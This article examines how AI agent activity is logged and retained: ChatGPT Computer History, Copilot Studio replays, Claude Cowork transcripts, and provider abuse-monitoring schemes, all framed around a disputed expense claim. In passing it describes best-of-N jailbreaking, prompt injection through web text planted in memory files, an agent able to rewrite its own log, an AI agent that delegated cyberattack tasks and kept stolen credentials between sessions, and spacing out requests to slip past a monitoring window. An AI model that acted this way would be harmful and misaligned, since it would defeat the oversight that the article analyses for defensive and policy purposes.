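OpenAI now protects the temporary record better. Chronicle kept its pictures in a folder that other programs could read, while Computer History keeps its events in a container that macOS reserves for the ChatGPT app and any other apps the user has allowed. *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the feature doesn't encrypt the events. The events also last up to eight times as long as Chronicle's pictures did. OpenAI says it doesn't keep its own copy of the events after processing or use them for training.

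The summaries are still plain text that any program running under the user's account may be able to read. Kaspersky considers them an attractive target for data-stealing malware because a model has already condensed the user's activity into a form that is easy to read. It estimates that a nosy relative or colleague at the keyboard could read through them in about five minutes.

Computer History is available to more people than Chronicle was. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say it is available to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. On 20 August, a week after the launch, OpenAI opened it to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It is off by default, and in a company an administrator has to allow it before each employee can choose whether to turn it on. But if the employer owns the Mac, the employer's administrators can generally read plain-text files on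 it, so an employee who opts in gets less protection from the employer than Recall offers.

Deleting something completely can take several steps. The user can remove a single entry, or clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, or everything. If ChatGPT has used the entry in a conversation, that conversation may contain the same information. According to Fortune (2026), the desktop app keeps conversations on the computer by default, but the user can choose to store them in the cloud, where OpenAI's retention rules apply. ChatGPT may also have saved the information as a memory in the user's account. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If the friend asks the user to erase every mention of the illness, the user may have to check the entries, conversations and saved memories.

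### What would hold up in the expense claim

Suppose the employer questions the €164 three weeks later. By then Computer History's events are gone, including one that might have shown the amount being entered in the form and the time of entry. The summary probably still exists.

MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* suggests how much detail it would contain. The feature wrote a new file every ten minutes, and the one the reviewer opened was nearly 700 words long and named the documents, apps and people involved. It was also fairly careful, recording that the user had queued a picture for upload but that no completed upload "was observed". A similar entry for the expense claim could show an investigator that the bank statement was open at 10:02, and perhaps that the form contained €164.

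Such a file would be a good lead but weak evidence, because a model wrote it and nobody can check it against the events once they are gone. The sample file describes every action as the user's. OpenAI's published descriptions don't explain how Computer History treats clicks and typing by an agent on the same Mac, so a summary might well attribute to the user something the agent did.

The file is also easy to change. OpenAI told Chronicle users that they could edit summaries to remove information but "should not manually add new information", though the plain-text format doesn't prevent additions. A user who had typed €164 could change the summary to blame the agent. An agent with command access could also rewrite the file, as could, usually, other software running under the same account. OpenAI's descriptions include no hash chain or outside copy that would reveal the change.

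A summary could contain false information planted by an attacker even if nobody has edited it. Vaughan warns that hostile text on a website could end up in a memory file and influence a later Codex session. The same text could mislead an investigator. If the hotel's web page included a hidden line giving the total as €164, the summary might include it as a fact about the stay.

A missing summary, like a missing Recall snapshot, proves little, especially since OpenAI recommends pausing the feature or excluding apps to protect privacy. An employer that treated every gap as suspicious would penalise employees for following that advice.

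ChatGPT agent's screenshots would have been much better evidence. They show the form, and OpenAI stores them outside the user's machine. The help page describes how a user can delete them but not how anyone could edit them. If the user had deleted the chat, OpenAI might still have had the screenshots three weeks later, but the employer could not have relied on this because "within 90 days" is only the maximum time before deletion.

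For an agent on the user's own Mac, the session transcript is a better place to look than the summaries. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, a guide to a forensic tool, lists the folders where Codex leaves session records and the ChatGPT desktop app's data, though the tool can't decrypt conversations from newer Mac versions. On Windows, *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) recovered chat history and system traces even after deletion. That could help an employee whose transcript has disappeared, but a bystander's message may also remain after the user tries to erase it.

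The employee might instead send the employer a link to a Codex chat. According to OpenAI's release notes, these links are fixed snapshots that leave out the agent's tool calls and mask text that looks like a password or key. This makes them safer to share but removes the actions the employer needs to see. To show that the agent typed 164.00, the employee would have to share the relevant part of the transcript itself. The employer could then compare its time and amount with the expense site's record.

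## Agent logs at work: Copilot Studio and Claude Cowork

An employee who shares a Codex chat decides what the employer gets to see. Companies that deploy agents usually want a record that doesn't depend on the employee's cooperation, and Microsoft and Anthropic both now sell one. Microsoft's Copilot Studio is a service for building agents, including agents that operate programs through the screen. Anthropic's Cowork handles files and websites for an employee, often on the employee's laptop. In this section, the machine's owner is always the employer and the user is an employee.

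### Logging before agents

Large organisations had established practices for security logs long before agents existed. *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), published by the standards institute NIST, sets them out for American federal agencies. NIST is drafting a replacement, according to its *Log Management* page, but the guide's main ideas apply fairly well to agents.

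The first is central collection, in which each machine sends its log entries to a server where staff read them. Malware often edits the log on the machine it has infected, but this leaves the server's copy unchanged. The server's copy would also be unchanged if an agent rewrote its own transcript on a laptop.

Kent and Souppaya also suggest separation of duties, in which someone other than a machine's administrator reviews its logs, so that the administrator can't switch logging off unnoticed. But a distant reviewer lacks context. In the guide's example, a log shows three restarts in an hour, and only the local administrator knows they were part of an update. Likewise, a reviewer who finds €164 in an expense form wouldn't know about the private dinner on the same card.

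Under the guide, organisations should decide in advance who may read each kind of log, how to record that access, how long to keep the entries and how to destroy them. They should also have a procedure for private material that gets into a log by accident, such as passwords and the text of emails, though with a screen agent such material gets in routinely.

These rules protect an employee from a curious administrator, but much less from the company, which writes the rules, runs the server and could alter the log stored there.

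### Copilot Studio: two copies of the screenshots

Microsoft gives administrators a session replay of each Copilot Studio agent run and a list of actions with their types, times and screen coordinates. A summary gives the instruction, the inputs, the duration, the average time per action, the machine's name and the login on it. Microsoft also lists the websites and programs the agent opened, the credentials it used, and how many times it escalated to a human.

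Microsoft explains the purpose of the replay with an example much like the expense claim. An agent makes an unexpected change in a business system, and the team can't tell why. The replay would show whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or ran into a hidden pop-up.

Microsoft encrypts the agent's passwords and keeps them from the model, so an investigator can use the log's list of credentials to see which login the agent used and when. If the expense site shows that the login was active at 3 a.m., when no run used it, somebody may have stolen it.

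Administrators can choose among three levels of detail. "All data", the default, includes screenshots. "Data without screenshots" leaves them out, and "Minimal" is currently identical to it. Without screenshots, a click at (512, 742) is as hard to interpret as in any other action list, though the website names help a little.

By default, the log lasts seven days. An administrator can extend that to 33,554,432 minutes, which is about 64 years, or enter 0 to keep the log forever.

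None of these settings affects the agent's transcript, a separate record that also contains screenshots. An administrator who chooses "Data without screenshots" to protect employees' privacy removes them from the replay but not from the transcript. The seven-day limit doesn't apply to the transcript either. In its instructions for the detailed log, Microsoft also tells administrators to allow transcripts to be saved, so a company that follows them will have the screenshots even if it wanted only the list of actions. I think many administrators will miss this, because the setting's name suggests that no screenshots are kept.

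Which machine the agent uses may affect privacy more than the choice of level. Microsoft also rents out cloud PCs for these agents. Like a separate desktop on Windows, a cloud PC keeps the employee's own screen out of the screenshots.

### How Cowork got its records

Cowork started with almost no central records. Anthropic released a preview on 12 January 2026, according to its *Release notes*. In March, Anthropic warned business customers in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) that Cowork activity was not included in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a company's software retrieve what its staff do with Claude. The conversation history was stored on each employee's computer, and administrators couldn't export it centrally. Anthropic advised companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work.

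Syracuse University had disabled Claude Cowork for everyone, mainly because it lacked an audit trail, according to the university's *Claude Cowork* page, last updated in February 2026. The university would not have known which files the agent opened and could not have investigated an incident. A session's history might also stay on a laptop indefinitely or disappear when someone wiped the disk. The lack of a log affected employees too, because they couldn't use Cowork for tasks the page suggests, such as putting together an expense report from photos of receipts.

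Cowork's first central record was a stream of events, sent to a server the employer chooses in OpenTelemetry, an open format for reporting what software is doing. In March, employers could use it to follow costs and tool activity. With the general release in April, Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced additional events that record which files the agent reads or changes and whether a person approved each action.

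Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* then announced full transcripts as a beta for Enterprise customers. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by a security company, dates their general availability to 26 August 2026. It adds that the audit log that administrators can download still contained no Cowork events in September. The Compliance API, however, gives a company much more than that log would.

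### What the employer receives

According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork sends an event when the employee submits a prompt, the model replies, a tool finishes, a person or an automated process approves or refuses an action, or the software calls the model. All events that follow from one prompt share an identifier. Current versions leave out the content of prompts, replies and tool inputs unless the company turns it on with a setting on each device.

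According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, even with content logging off, the stream includes the user's email address, the paths of connected folders, and error messages, which sometimes repeat part of the failed request. A path that ends in "Divorce" or "Clinic letters" is itself private information. The events also include the time of every prompt, the name of each tool and the cost of each call to the model.

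Some older versions of the app send content by default. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes prompts and tool details arriving automatically. A company that still runs these versions may therefore be collecting its employees' prompts without having decided to.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that Anthropic records the conversation on its own servers as requests arrive, so the employer installs nothing on the laptop. The transcript contains the employee's prompts, the model's replies, the agent's tool calls and the text those calls returned. It omits the model's reasoning and replaces each image with a short note. Anthropic does not mask passwords, personal data or anything else in the text.

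Anthropic keeps the transcripts of sessions on employees' machines for six years unless the employer sets its own limit. An employee whose agent carries out 20 tasks each workday, each in its own session, would accumulate about 30,000 transcripts over six years. The Compliance API does not yet support deleting them. Deleting the history on the laptop probably doesn't remove them either, because Anthropic says that only the retention period determines when such a session disappears from the list.

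| | Copilot Studio log | Cowork events | Cowork transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by | Employer, in Microsoft's cloud | Employer | Anthropic |
| Prompt or instruction | Yes | Only with content on | Yes |
| Screenshots | Yes, by default | No | No |
| Approval or escalation | Number of escalations | Each approval decision | Not as a separate record |
| Default retention | 7 days | Employer decides | 6 years |

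### Gaps that stay gaps

Anthropic advises companies, in its course for administrators, to turn on recording before anyone gets access, because nobody can fill in the earlier period later. Anthropic captures transcripts of sessions on employees' machines only while a company has the Compliance API enabled. Sessions that ended before the company enabled it aren't listed, and a session already running at that point appears only from the first request Anthropic captured. Cowork also sends no events until the company has named a server to receive them.

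The laptop may still have its own history of the missing period. An employer that owns the machine can examine the disk, but only one laptop at a time, and the employee or the agent may have changed the files.

Retention settings can also create gaps in the logs. If a company shortens the retention period, it immediately can no longer see older sessions, and lengthening the period again doesn't restore anything that has expired.

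Sessions from any date can also be missing, because Anthropic captures them only while employees are signed in with their work account. Harmonic Security points out that an employee can switch to a personal account on the same laptop unless the company's network blocks it, an option that Team plans don't have. An employer that finds no session on the day of the claim therefore can't rule out that an agent was involved.

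### The security team's case

The most obvious benefit of these logs is attribution. Niemi, who writes about the security team at the software company Elastic, reconstructs sessions from the user's email address, the session number and the order of events. The approval events record whether an employee accepted one action, chose "always allow", or had a setting that allowed the action without asking anyone. In a dispute over who submitted an expense claim, this could matter more than the text of the prompt, although a click on "accept" doesn't prove that the employee read the form.

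Niemi describes the event counter as rising steadily through a session, but Anthropic now warns that it restarts when a session resumes after a pause. Investigators who sort events by the counter alone could therefore place an approval after the action it was meant to allow.

Elastic also compares the agent's events with those of its endpoint monitoring, which records the programs that run on a machine. For Claude Code, the agent's events show the command it chose, and the endpoint events show what happened on the laptop. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the laptop, and Anthropic is testing a way for companies to run their monitoring software inside that virtual machine, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes.

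The transcript on Anthropic's servers is also a second record, and a fairly good one, because neither the employee nor the agent can reach it and employers can only read it. If someone edits earlier replies in the history on the laptop and then continues the conversation, Anthropic marks any reply it can't match to one it captured as unverified. Tool results are a weak point, because they come from the laptop. Software there could falsely report that the form contained €140, and Anthropic would record that amount.

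Another reason to keep transcripts is legal discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit hand over relevant documents. Anthropic lists it among the purposes of the Compliance API. Without a central copy, a company would have to collect laptops, some of which might have been wiped.

Logs can also protect an employee whose account is taken over by a thief. They record the thief's prompts, tool calls and times, which the employee can disown, and a security team can search them for commands or connections that don't fit. Without the logs, the employee might get the blame. But the logs can also be stolen. A single Compliance API key can cover every organisation under a parent company, and whoever has it can read years of unmasked transcripts, including any passwords in them.

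### The worker's case

An agent's log also records the person who gives it work. Even if the log leaves out the content of prompts, their timestamps show when an employee starts work, how long they pause and whether they work in the evening. The approval events show how carefully they check the agent's actions. If the log includes content, the employer can also read questions the employee was embarrassed to ask a colleague.

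The employer can look at some of this without suspecting anyone. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a spend report with a row for each person and model, a list of the members with the most chats, and a leaderboard for Claude Code. The Cowork dashboard mostly shows totals, but companies can get each user's Cowork activity through a separate interface.

These figures are poor measures of a person's work. The average time per action in Copilot Studio depends on the model and the speed of the website. A high bill may be due to a wasteful employee or a difficult project. Escalations may result from vague instructions, a badly designed form or a properly cautious agent. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks in the cloud while the employee is asleep.

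Private matters are harder to keep out of the logs than the pace of an employee's work. Anthropic said in its April announcement that the software company Jamf used Cowork to turn a performance review into a 45-minute guided self-evaluation. A transcript of such a session would include the employee's first answers as well as the ones they submitted, and an employer with the Compliance API could retrieve both.

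In September 2026 Anthropic introduced smart reports, in which Claude reads a sample of a team's transcripts from up to 28 days and reports on the work, its cost and what went wrong. Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* says companies should not use them to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. Names stay hidden unless an owner allows viewers to reveal them, and the system logs each time a viewer reveals one. Sessions about health, union activity, personal life and several other subjects count only towards totals, and nobody can query the report about them.

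These limits are sensible, but they apply only to the reports. The employer can still retrieve the underlying transcripts with names attached and have any model read them and answer questions about them, including questions about union organising. Only the company's own rules and the law restrict this, and the law limits such monitoring more in Europe than in America. Hiding names in the reports may also do little for privacy in a small team, where colleagues can often tell who was working on what.

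It is less clear whether employers judge people by these logs. Worklytics, which sells workplace analytics, offers to turn exports of Claude usage into measures of adoption and proficiency, and advertises figures on "AI fluency" by team, so at least one seller expects demand. Neither that offer nor Anthropic's warning is evidence that an employer has promoted, disciplined or dismissed anyone because of an agent's log, and a company might buy such figures to plan training. For now the worker's case rests on what employers could do with the records. I still find it strong, because an employer can keep a transcript for six years and use it much later for another purpose.

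### The expense claim on a company laptop

Suppose a Copilot Studio agent files the hotel claim on the employee's own desktop, and the finance department queries the €164 three weeks later. Under the default settings, the replay, which is the record designed for investigations, expired two weeks earlier. The company may still have the transcript, with screenshots of the form, the bank statement and perhaps the friend's message, even though it had the least reason to keep those pictures.

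If finance had asked within the week, the replay would probably have settled the matter by showing whether the agent typed the higher figure and whether the bank statement was open beside the form.

On Anthropic's business plans, computer use doesn't work in tasks that employees start with the "Cowork" option, but the company is gradually offering it in a newer version of the app that combines Cowork with chat. In an ordinary Cowork task, the agent would more likely fill in the form in the app's built-in browser, after the employee had connected a folder containing the receipt.

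With content turned off, the event stream would show that this employee's agent used the browser at 10:02 and whether somebody approved the action, but not the amount. The transcript would probably include the amount, as part of the call in which the agent typed it. It would include the friend's message only if the agent had read it as text. If the bank statement was in the connected folder and the agent extracted its text, every payment on it could be in the transcript for six years. If the software instead sent the statement to the model as a PDF, the employer would find only a note that there had been a PDF.

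Some of the missing screenshots may still exist, because Anthropic runs safety checks on what the agent does in the browser. Those checks can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic may keep a copy with its record of the check.

Finance doesn't need direct access to any of these archives. Following Kent and Souppaya's separation of duties, somebody outside finance and outside the employee's line of management could open the one relevant session and pass on only the amount, the time and the approval. The company would log that it had opened the transcript and give the employee the same extract. The employee could compare it with the history on the laptop, unless the employer had already taken the laptop back and wiped it.

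## When the model provider wants to keep the record

Employers can read Cowork transcripts through the Compliance API. Providers also keep prompts and responses themselves, to catch people and agents that misuse their models. Between June and November 2026, this led to conflict between Anthropic and business customers whose contracts had not allowed it to keep any of this data. These customers are organisations that pay for the model and usually own the machine, and the users are their employees.

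### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to keep prompts and responses, including a screen agent's screenshots, after it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI's staff can't review the content and that the company doesn't train on it unless the customer opts in. Otherwise, OpenAI normally keeps developers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs it uses to detect abuse. Customers have to apply for zero data retention, and OpenAI decides who gets it.

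OpenAI's guide to data controls lists exceptions to zero data retention. Some services don't qualify, including one that saves conversations until the customer deletes them. Even for services that do, OpenAI's machines may still hold an encrypted cache for up to 24 hours so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice.

The most important exception for a screen agent is that OpenAI scans the images it receives, including computer-use screenshots, for child sexual abuse material. It keeps the images its classifier flags for human review, because US law requires it to report such material. If the classifier wrongly flagged a family's beach photo, the reviewer would see the whole screenshot, including any bank statement open beside the photo.

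### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older models but had to give it up wherever they used the new ones.

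The rule made no difference to most people. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic already kept content from consumer plans, and from chat and Cowork on its Enterprise plan. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention on Anthropic's developer platform, in Claude Code, or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are detectable only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't distinguish the failed attempts from unrelated refusals.

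Stolen logins raise a similar problem. A thief using a company's account may send requests that look ordinary individually and stand out only when compared with the account's usual activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

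These examples are a good reason to keep some record, but they don't show how long to keep it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. The 2026 break-ins don't show how long is enough either, since OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face within a week of its end, while Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own.

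By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained content. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it. Anthropic says that a "tamper-proof" log records each access and that the reviewers can't suppress or change it. Eligible organisations could get their own log of these accesses and add encryption keys they controlled. Anthropic could keep content for more than 30 days if it was flagged or if the law required it.

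### What customers objected to

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the companies Anthropic consulted generally accepted the security argument but had difficulty with Anthropic keeping the record. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and extend its audits to that company. Many firms also work under rules about who may see particular documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to review these documents, which Anthropic's reviewers lack.

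CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic still keeps content for at least 30 days by default, including content from Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Some organisations can now avoid having Anthropic hold the data.

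### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. OpenAI accepted Anthropic's premise that some dangers appear only when a system looks at several interactions together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A researcher might have either conversation, but the two together suggest an attack.

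The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* by Convective, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. Convective also summarises OpenAI's instructions for customers. Its summary and OpenAI's own description together give the following path for a screenshot from a customer with zero data retention.

1. The agent's software sends the screenshot to OpenAI, and the model replies. Automated checks look at this exchange on its own, as they did before.
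2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or it falls into a sample, OpenAI's system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that says where the record is, but no copy of it.
4. Automated systems read related records together and look for patterns.
5. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal, which gives only the category and severity.

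Storing only some exchanges is better for privacy than storing all of them, but it can miss evidence of an attack. If the provider sampled one exchange in ten and no classifier referred either of the questions in Houze's example, both would be stored only one time in a hundred. A campaign of 300 requests would be much easier to spot, because about 30 of them would be stored. The scheme is therefore likely to work better against persistent attackers than against careful ones, unless its classifiers are good at identifying the first harmless-looking step. This is hard to do, as OpenAI found when its first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack missed most of the activity.

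OpenAI also announced an option in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. By late November its guide described a related arrangement, Private Retention, which OpenAI can impose on particular customers for particular models after written notice. OpenAI then keeps their content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it. That exception suggests somebody could decrypt the logs, perhaps with the customer's help.

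The same guide gives OpenAI a stronger power called Safety Retention. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can end a customer's zero data retention for certain models, keep content that its classifiers flag, and have staff read it. In August OpenAI had pointed out that some providers' demands to retain sensitive content conflicted with customers' obligations, but Safety Retention lets it make a similar demand, though only of selected customers and for flagged content.

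### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview. It had developed the design with more than 100 customers, though Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part. Anthropic was also under considerable commercial pressure, since businesses provide most of its revenue and it was preparing to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

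Under this scheme, the prompts and responses go to the customer's cloud storage, such as a bucket at Amazon or Google. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, decide who has access and log each access. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic, dropping the oldest part as new traffic arrives, for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

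When the monitoring finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that the alert contains no prompts or responses, and that the customer's security team can fetch it from storage or feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. To see what happened, the team has to open the stored conversation. The chief information security officer of Wells Fargo said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

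When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through a version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the detection safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Customers then have to trust Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, with the decrypted text.

Before the public beta opened in November, Anthropic offered eligible organisations ordinary zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company can withdraw this arrangement, for example in response to misuse. The offer is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, which called 30 days of retention essential against sophisticated attacks. Anthropic accepted that it would have no stored history from these organisations to analyse for weeks or months. It may have judged that established companies pose less risk than unknown ones, or that losing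 them would cost too much.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores content | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | Customer |
| What they store | All prompts and responses | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sample picks | Prompts and responses |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, though eligible customers can add their own | OpenAI, and also the customer if it turns this on | Customer, if it turns this on |
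| Who investigates an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer | Customer |
| How long | 30 days, or more if flagged | 30 days | Rolling window of undisclosed length |

### If the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer works well when the wrongdoer is a thief with an employee's login or an agent that has exceeded its task. The customer's security team can lock the account, and it knows things that Anthropic's staff wouldn't, such as whether the customer had hired someone to test its defences that week.

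It works badly if the customer is the attacker. A criminal group that had set up a company to buy access would receive a notice that its activity had attracted attention. Under OpenAI's scheme, OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity, and could suspend the account. Anthropic announced in September that flags go "directly to the customer" but didn't say whether it gets a copy. Anthropic still checks each request as it arrives and can act on what it finds, but it had described those checks as insufficient against attacks spread over many requests.

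The main protection may be that neither company offers its scheme to everyone. OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention individually, and Anthropic gives instructions for joining only to eligible organisations. A bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for hackers, but the protection would weaken if the providers extended the schemes to thousands of small firms they know little about.

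A dishonest customer could also delete the evidence. OpenAI's instructions forbid storage rules that delete records within 30 days, but the customer controls the storage and could break that rule. OpenAI's index would still list the missing record, so OpenAI could notice the deletion, much as an outside party with an anchored fingerprint can notice a shortened log. But OpenAI couldn't recover the content. Withdrawing the decryption key would have the same effect as deleting the file. The Stack reports that customers of Anthropic's scheme can store the data under their own retention policies, but it is unclear whether they can set a period shorter than the monitoring requires.

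The loss would be serious in an investigation. METR depended on the agents' transcripts to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. If a customer's agents did something similar, OpenAI might have only an index and an alert for high-severity cyber misuse. It would get the rest only if the customer agreed to share its records or a court ordered it to. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), arguing that the system isn't a forensic record and that OpenAI wants the customer to hold the details of the case while the provider holds the alert.

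Honest customers may have trouble too. If the automated system flags a security firm's legitimate work as an attack, OpenAI may restrict the firm's account based on a category and a severity. Nobody at OpenAI can look at the content to check for a mistake. The firm can appeal by sharing the relevant material, but that would be difficult for a law firm that chose zero data retention because it isn't allowed to show its clients' documents to outsiders. Under the 30-day rule, one of Anthropic's reviewers could have cleared up the mistake without asking the customer for the material.

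### What outsiders can check

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. By late November, its guide to data controls referred customers to an appendix of that paper for details of Private Retention, so the paper exists. But a white paper describes a design, and customers also need to know whether the running system matches it.

Customers can check part of this themselves by looking at which records arrive in their storage and when they expire. If they control the keys and have logging switched on, they can also see each request to decrypt a record. An unexpected burst of requests at night would be a reason to investigate.

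The customer's logs stop when the provider's system receives the decrypted text, so they can't show what the system did with the text, whether it kept any, or whether the signal it sent back contained only a category and a severity. The provider's computers also have to process every screenshot for the model to respond to it. Convective notes that OpenAI's promise about access applies to its personnel, and that its automated systems still process the content.

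An enclave could narrow this gap by showing the customer which program handles the decrypted records. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, describes this approach in the summary of a talk. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the evidence shown to the customer identifies one exact version of the program. A provider will want to revise its detection software often as attackers change their methods, and after each revision someone outside the provider has to decide whether the new version deserves the same trust. Tetali doesn't say in the summary that Private Safety Processing uses an enclave, and OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention one.

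Outsiders also can't tell yet how well either scheme detects misuse, because neither announcement gives detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic's also omits the length of its rolling window, and Help Net Security points out that attackers could try to hide by spacing out their activity. With a seven-day window, for example, an attacker who made one suspicious request every eight days would never have two in the same window. Publishing the length would help customers judge the scheme but would also help such attackers, so Anthropic may have a good reason not to publish it.

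### Private subscribers

Anthropic's consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) have never had zero data retention, and Axios reports that OpenAI's version doesn't apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. People on these plans can delete their chats and wait for the provider's deletion period to pass, but they can't have the content stored under their own keys.

A private person who runs OpenClaw usually connects it to a provider through an account on the provider's developer platform. At OpenAI, the agent's prompts and screenshots then normally go into the 30-day abuse logs. OpenAI could in principle approve such a person for zero data retention. But the requirements are written for organisations, since the customer takes responsibility for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies, and Private Safety Processing also requires the customer to set up and maintain a storage system.

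Providers have a legitimate reason to treat private users differently. They know much less about them than about a bank, and a criminal can open a new personal account in minutes. Still, private users have the least power to negotiate and get the weakest protection, even though their screens are the most likely to show family photos, medical letters and messages from friends.

### What an employee gains

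When customers praise these schemes for keeping "our data" under "our keys", they mean the organisation's data. An employee may have less privacy after the change. Anthropic or a cloud company held the stored screenshots under the 30-day rule, and a few strangers might read one if a system flagged it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the screenshots are in the employer's storage, and the employer decides who may open it.

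The amounts could be large. Suppose a company has a thousand employees, each with an agent that carries out 800 steps a day and takes one 100-kilobyte screenshot per step. In a month with 22 working days, the agents would produce 17.6 million screenshots, or about 1.8 terabytes. If the window covers a month and the system stores each screenshot once, the employer's cloud would hold all of them. Many employers could already have kept the screenshots by configuring the agent's own software to save them. But some would have chosen not to, and the safety monitoring now gives them a reason to keep them.

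OpenAI's scheme may expose employees less, because it stores only some exchanges. Convective writes that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record if the customer has turned on its own keys, but doesn't say whether the customer's key alone can. If decryption takes both keys, the employer couldn't browse the records without OpenAI's cooperation, which would protect employees fairly well.

Both new schemes also change who reviews alerts. Suppose an employee reads about a kind of malware in the news and asks the agent how it works, and the monitoring flags the question. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer at Anthropic might have read the conversation and dismissed the flag. Under either new scheme, a colleague in the security team investigates it. The colleague understands the employee's job better, but may also remember the episode at the next performance review. Separating duties so that managers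 can't access the archive would reduce this risk.

The employee in the expense claim stands to lose a record held by an independent party. Suppose the employer had built its own expense agent on Claude Fable 5 and questioned the €164 three weeks later. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic would still have the screenshots of the form and the bank statement. The employee would have no routine way to get them, because Anthropic's customer is the employer, but neither the employee nor the employer could alter them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic keeps no copy once the data has reached the employer's storage, so an employer that found a screenshot showing the agent's mistake could delete it and blame the employee.

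Anthropic could make altered or missing records detectable without keeping any of their content. Before handing over each exchange, it could compute a salted fingerprint and keep that with the time. It would send the salt to the employer's storage along with the exchange. If the employer later produced an altered record, the fingerprint wouldn't match. If the employer produced nothing, the stored fingerprint would show that a record had once existed. OpenAI's index already shows this for the exchanges it covers. Employees would also need a right to have the fingerprints checked, which neither company's announcement offers.

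## Keeping the record on the owner's machine and revealing less of it

An owner who doesn't want a provider to hold an agent's log can keep the log on their own machine. In this section, the user owns the laptop except in cases that involve an employer.

### Two products with local logs

BrowserOS neo is a web browser that agents such as Claude Code and Codex can use. It stores the whole audit trail in one folder in the user's home directory. The folder contains a database of sessions and actions, a JPEG of most steps, and replay data. The replay rebuilds the page the agent saw, including scrolling and changes, and the user can jump to any step.

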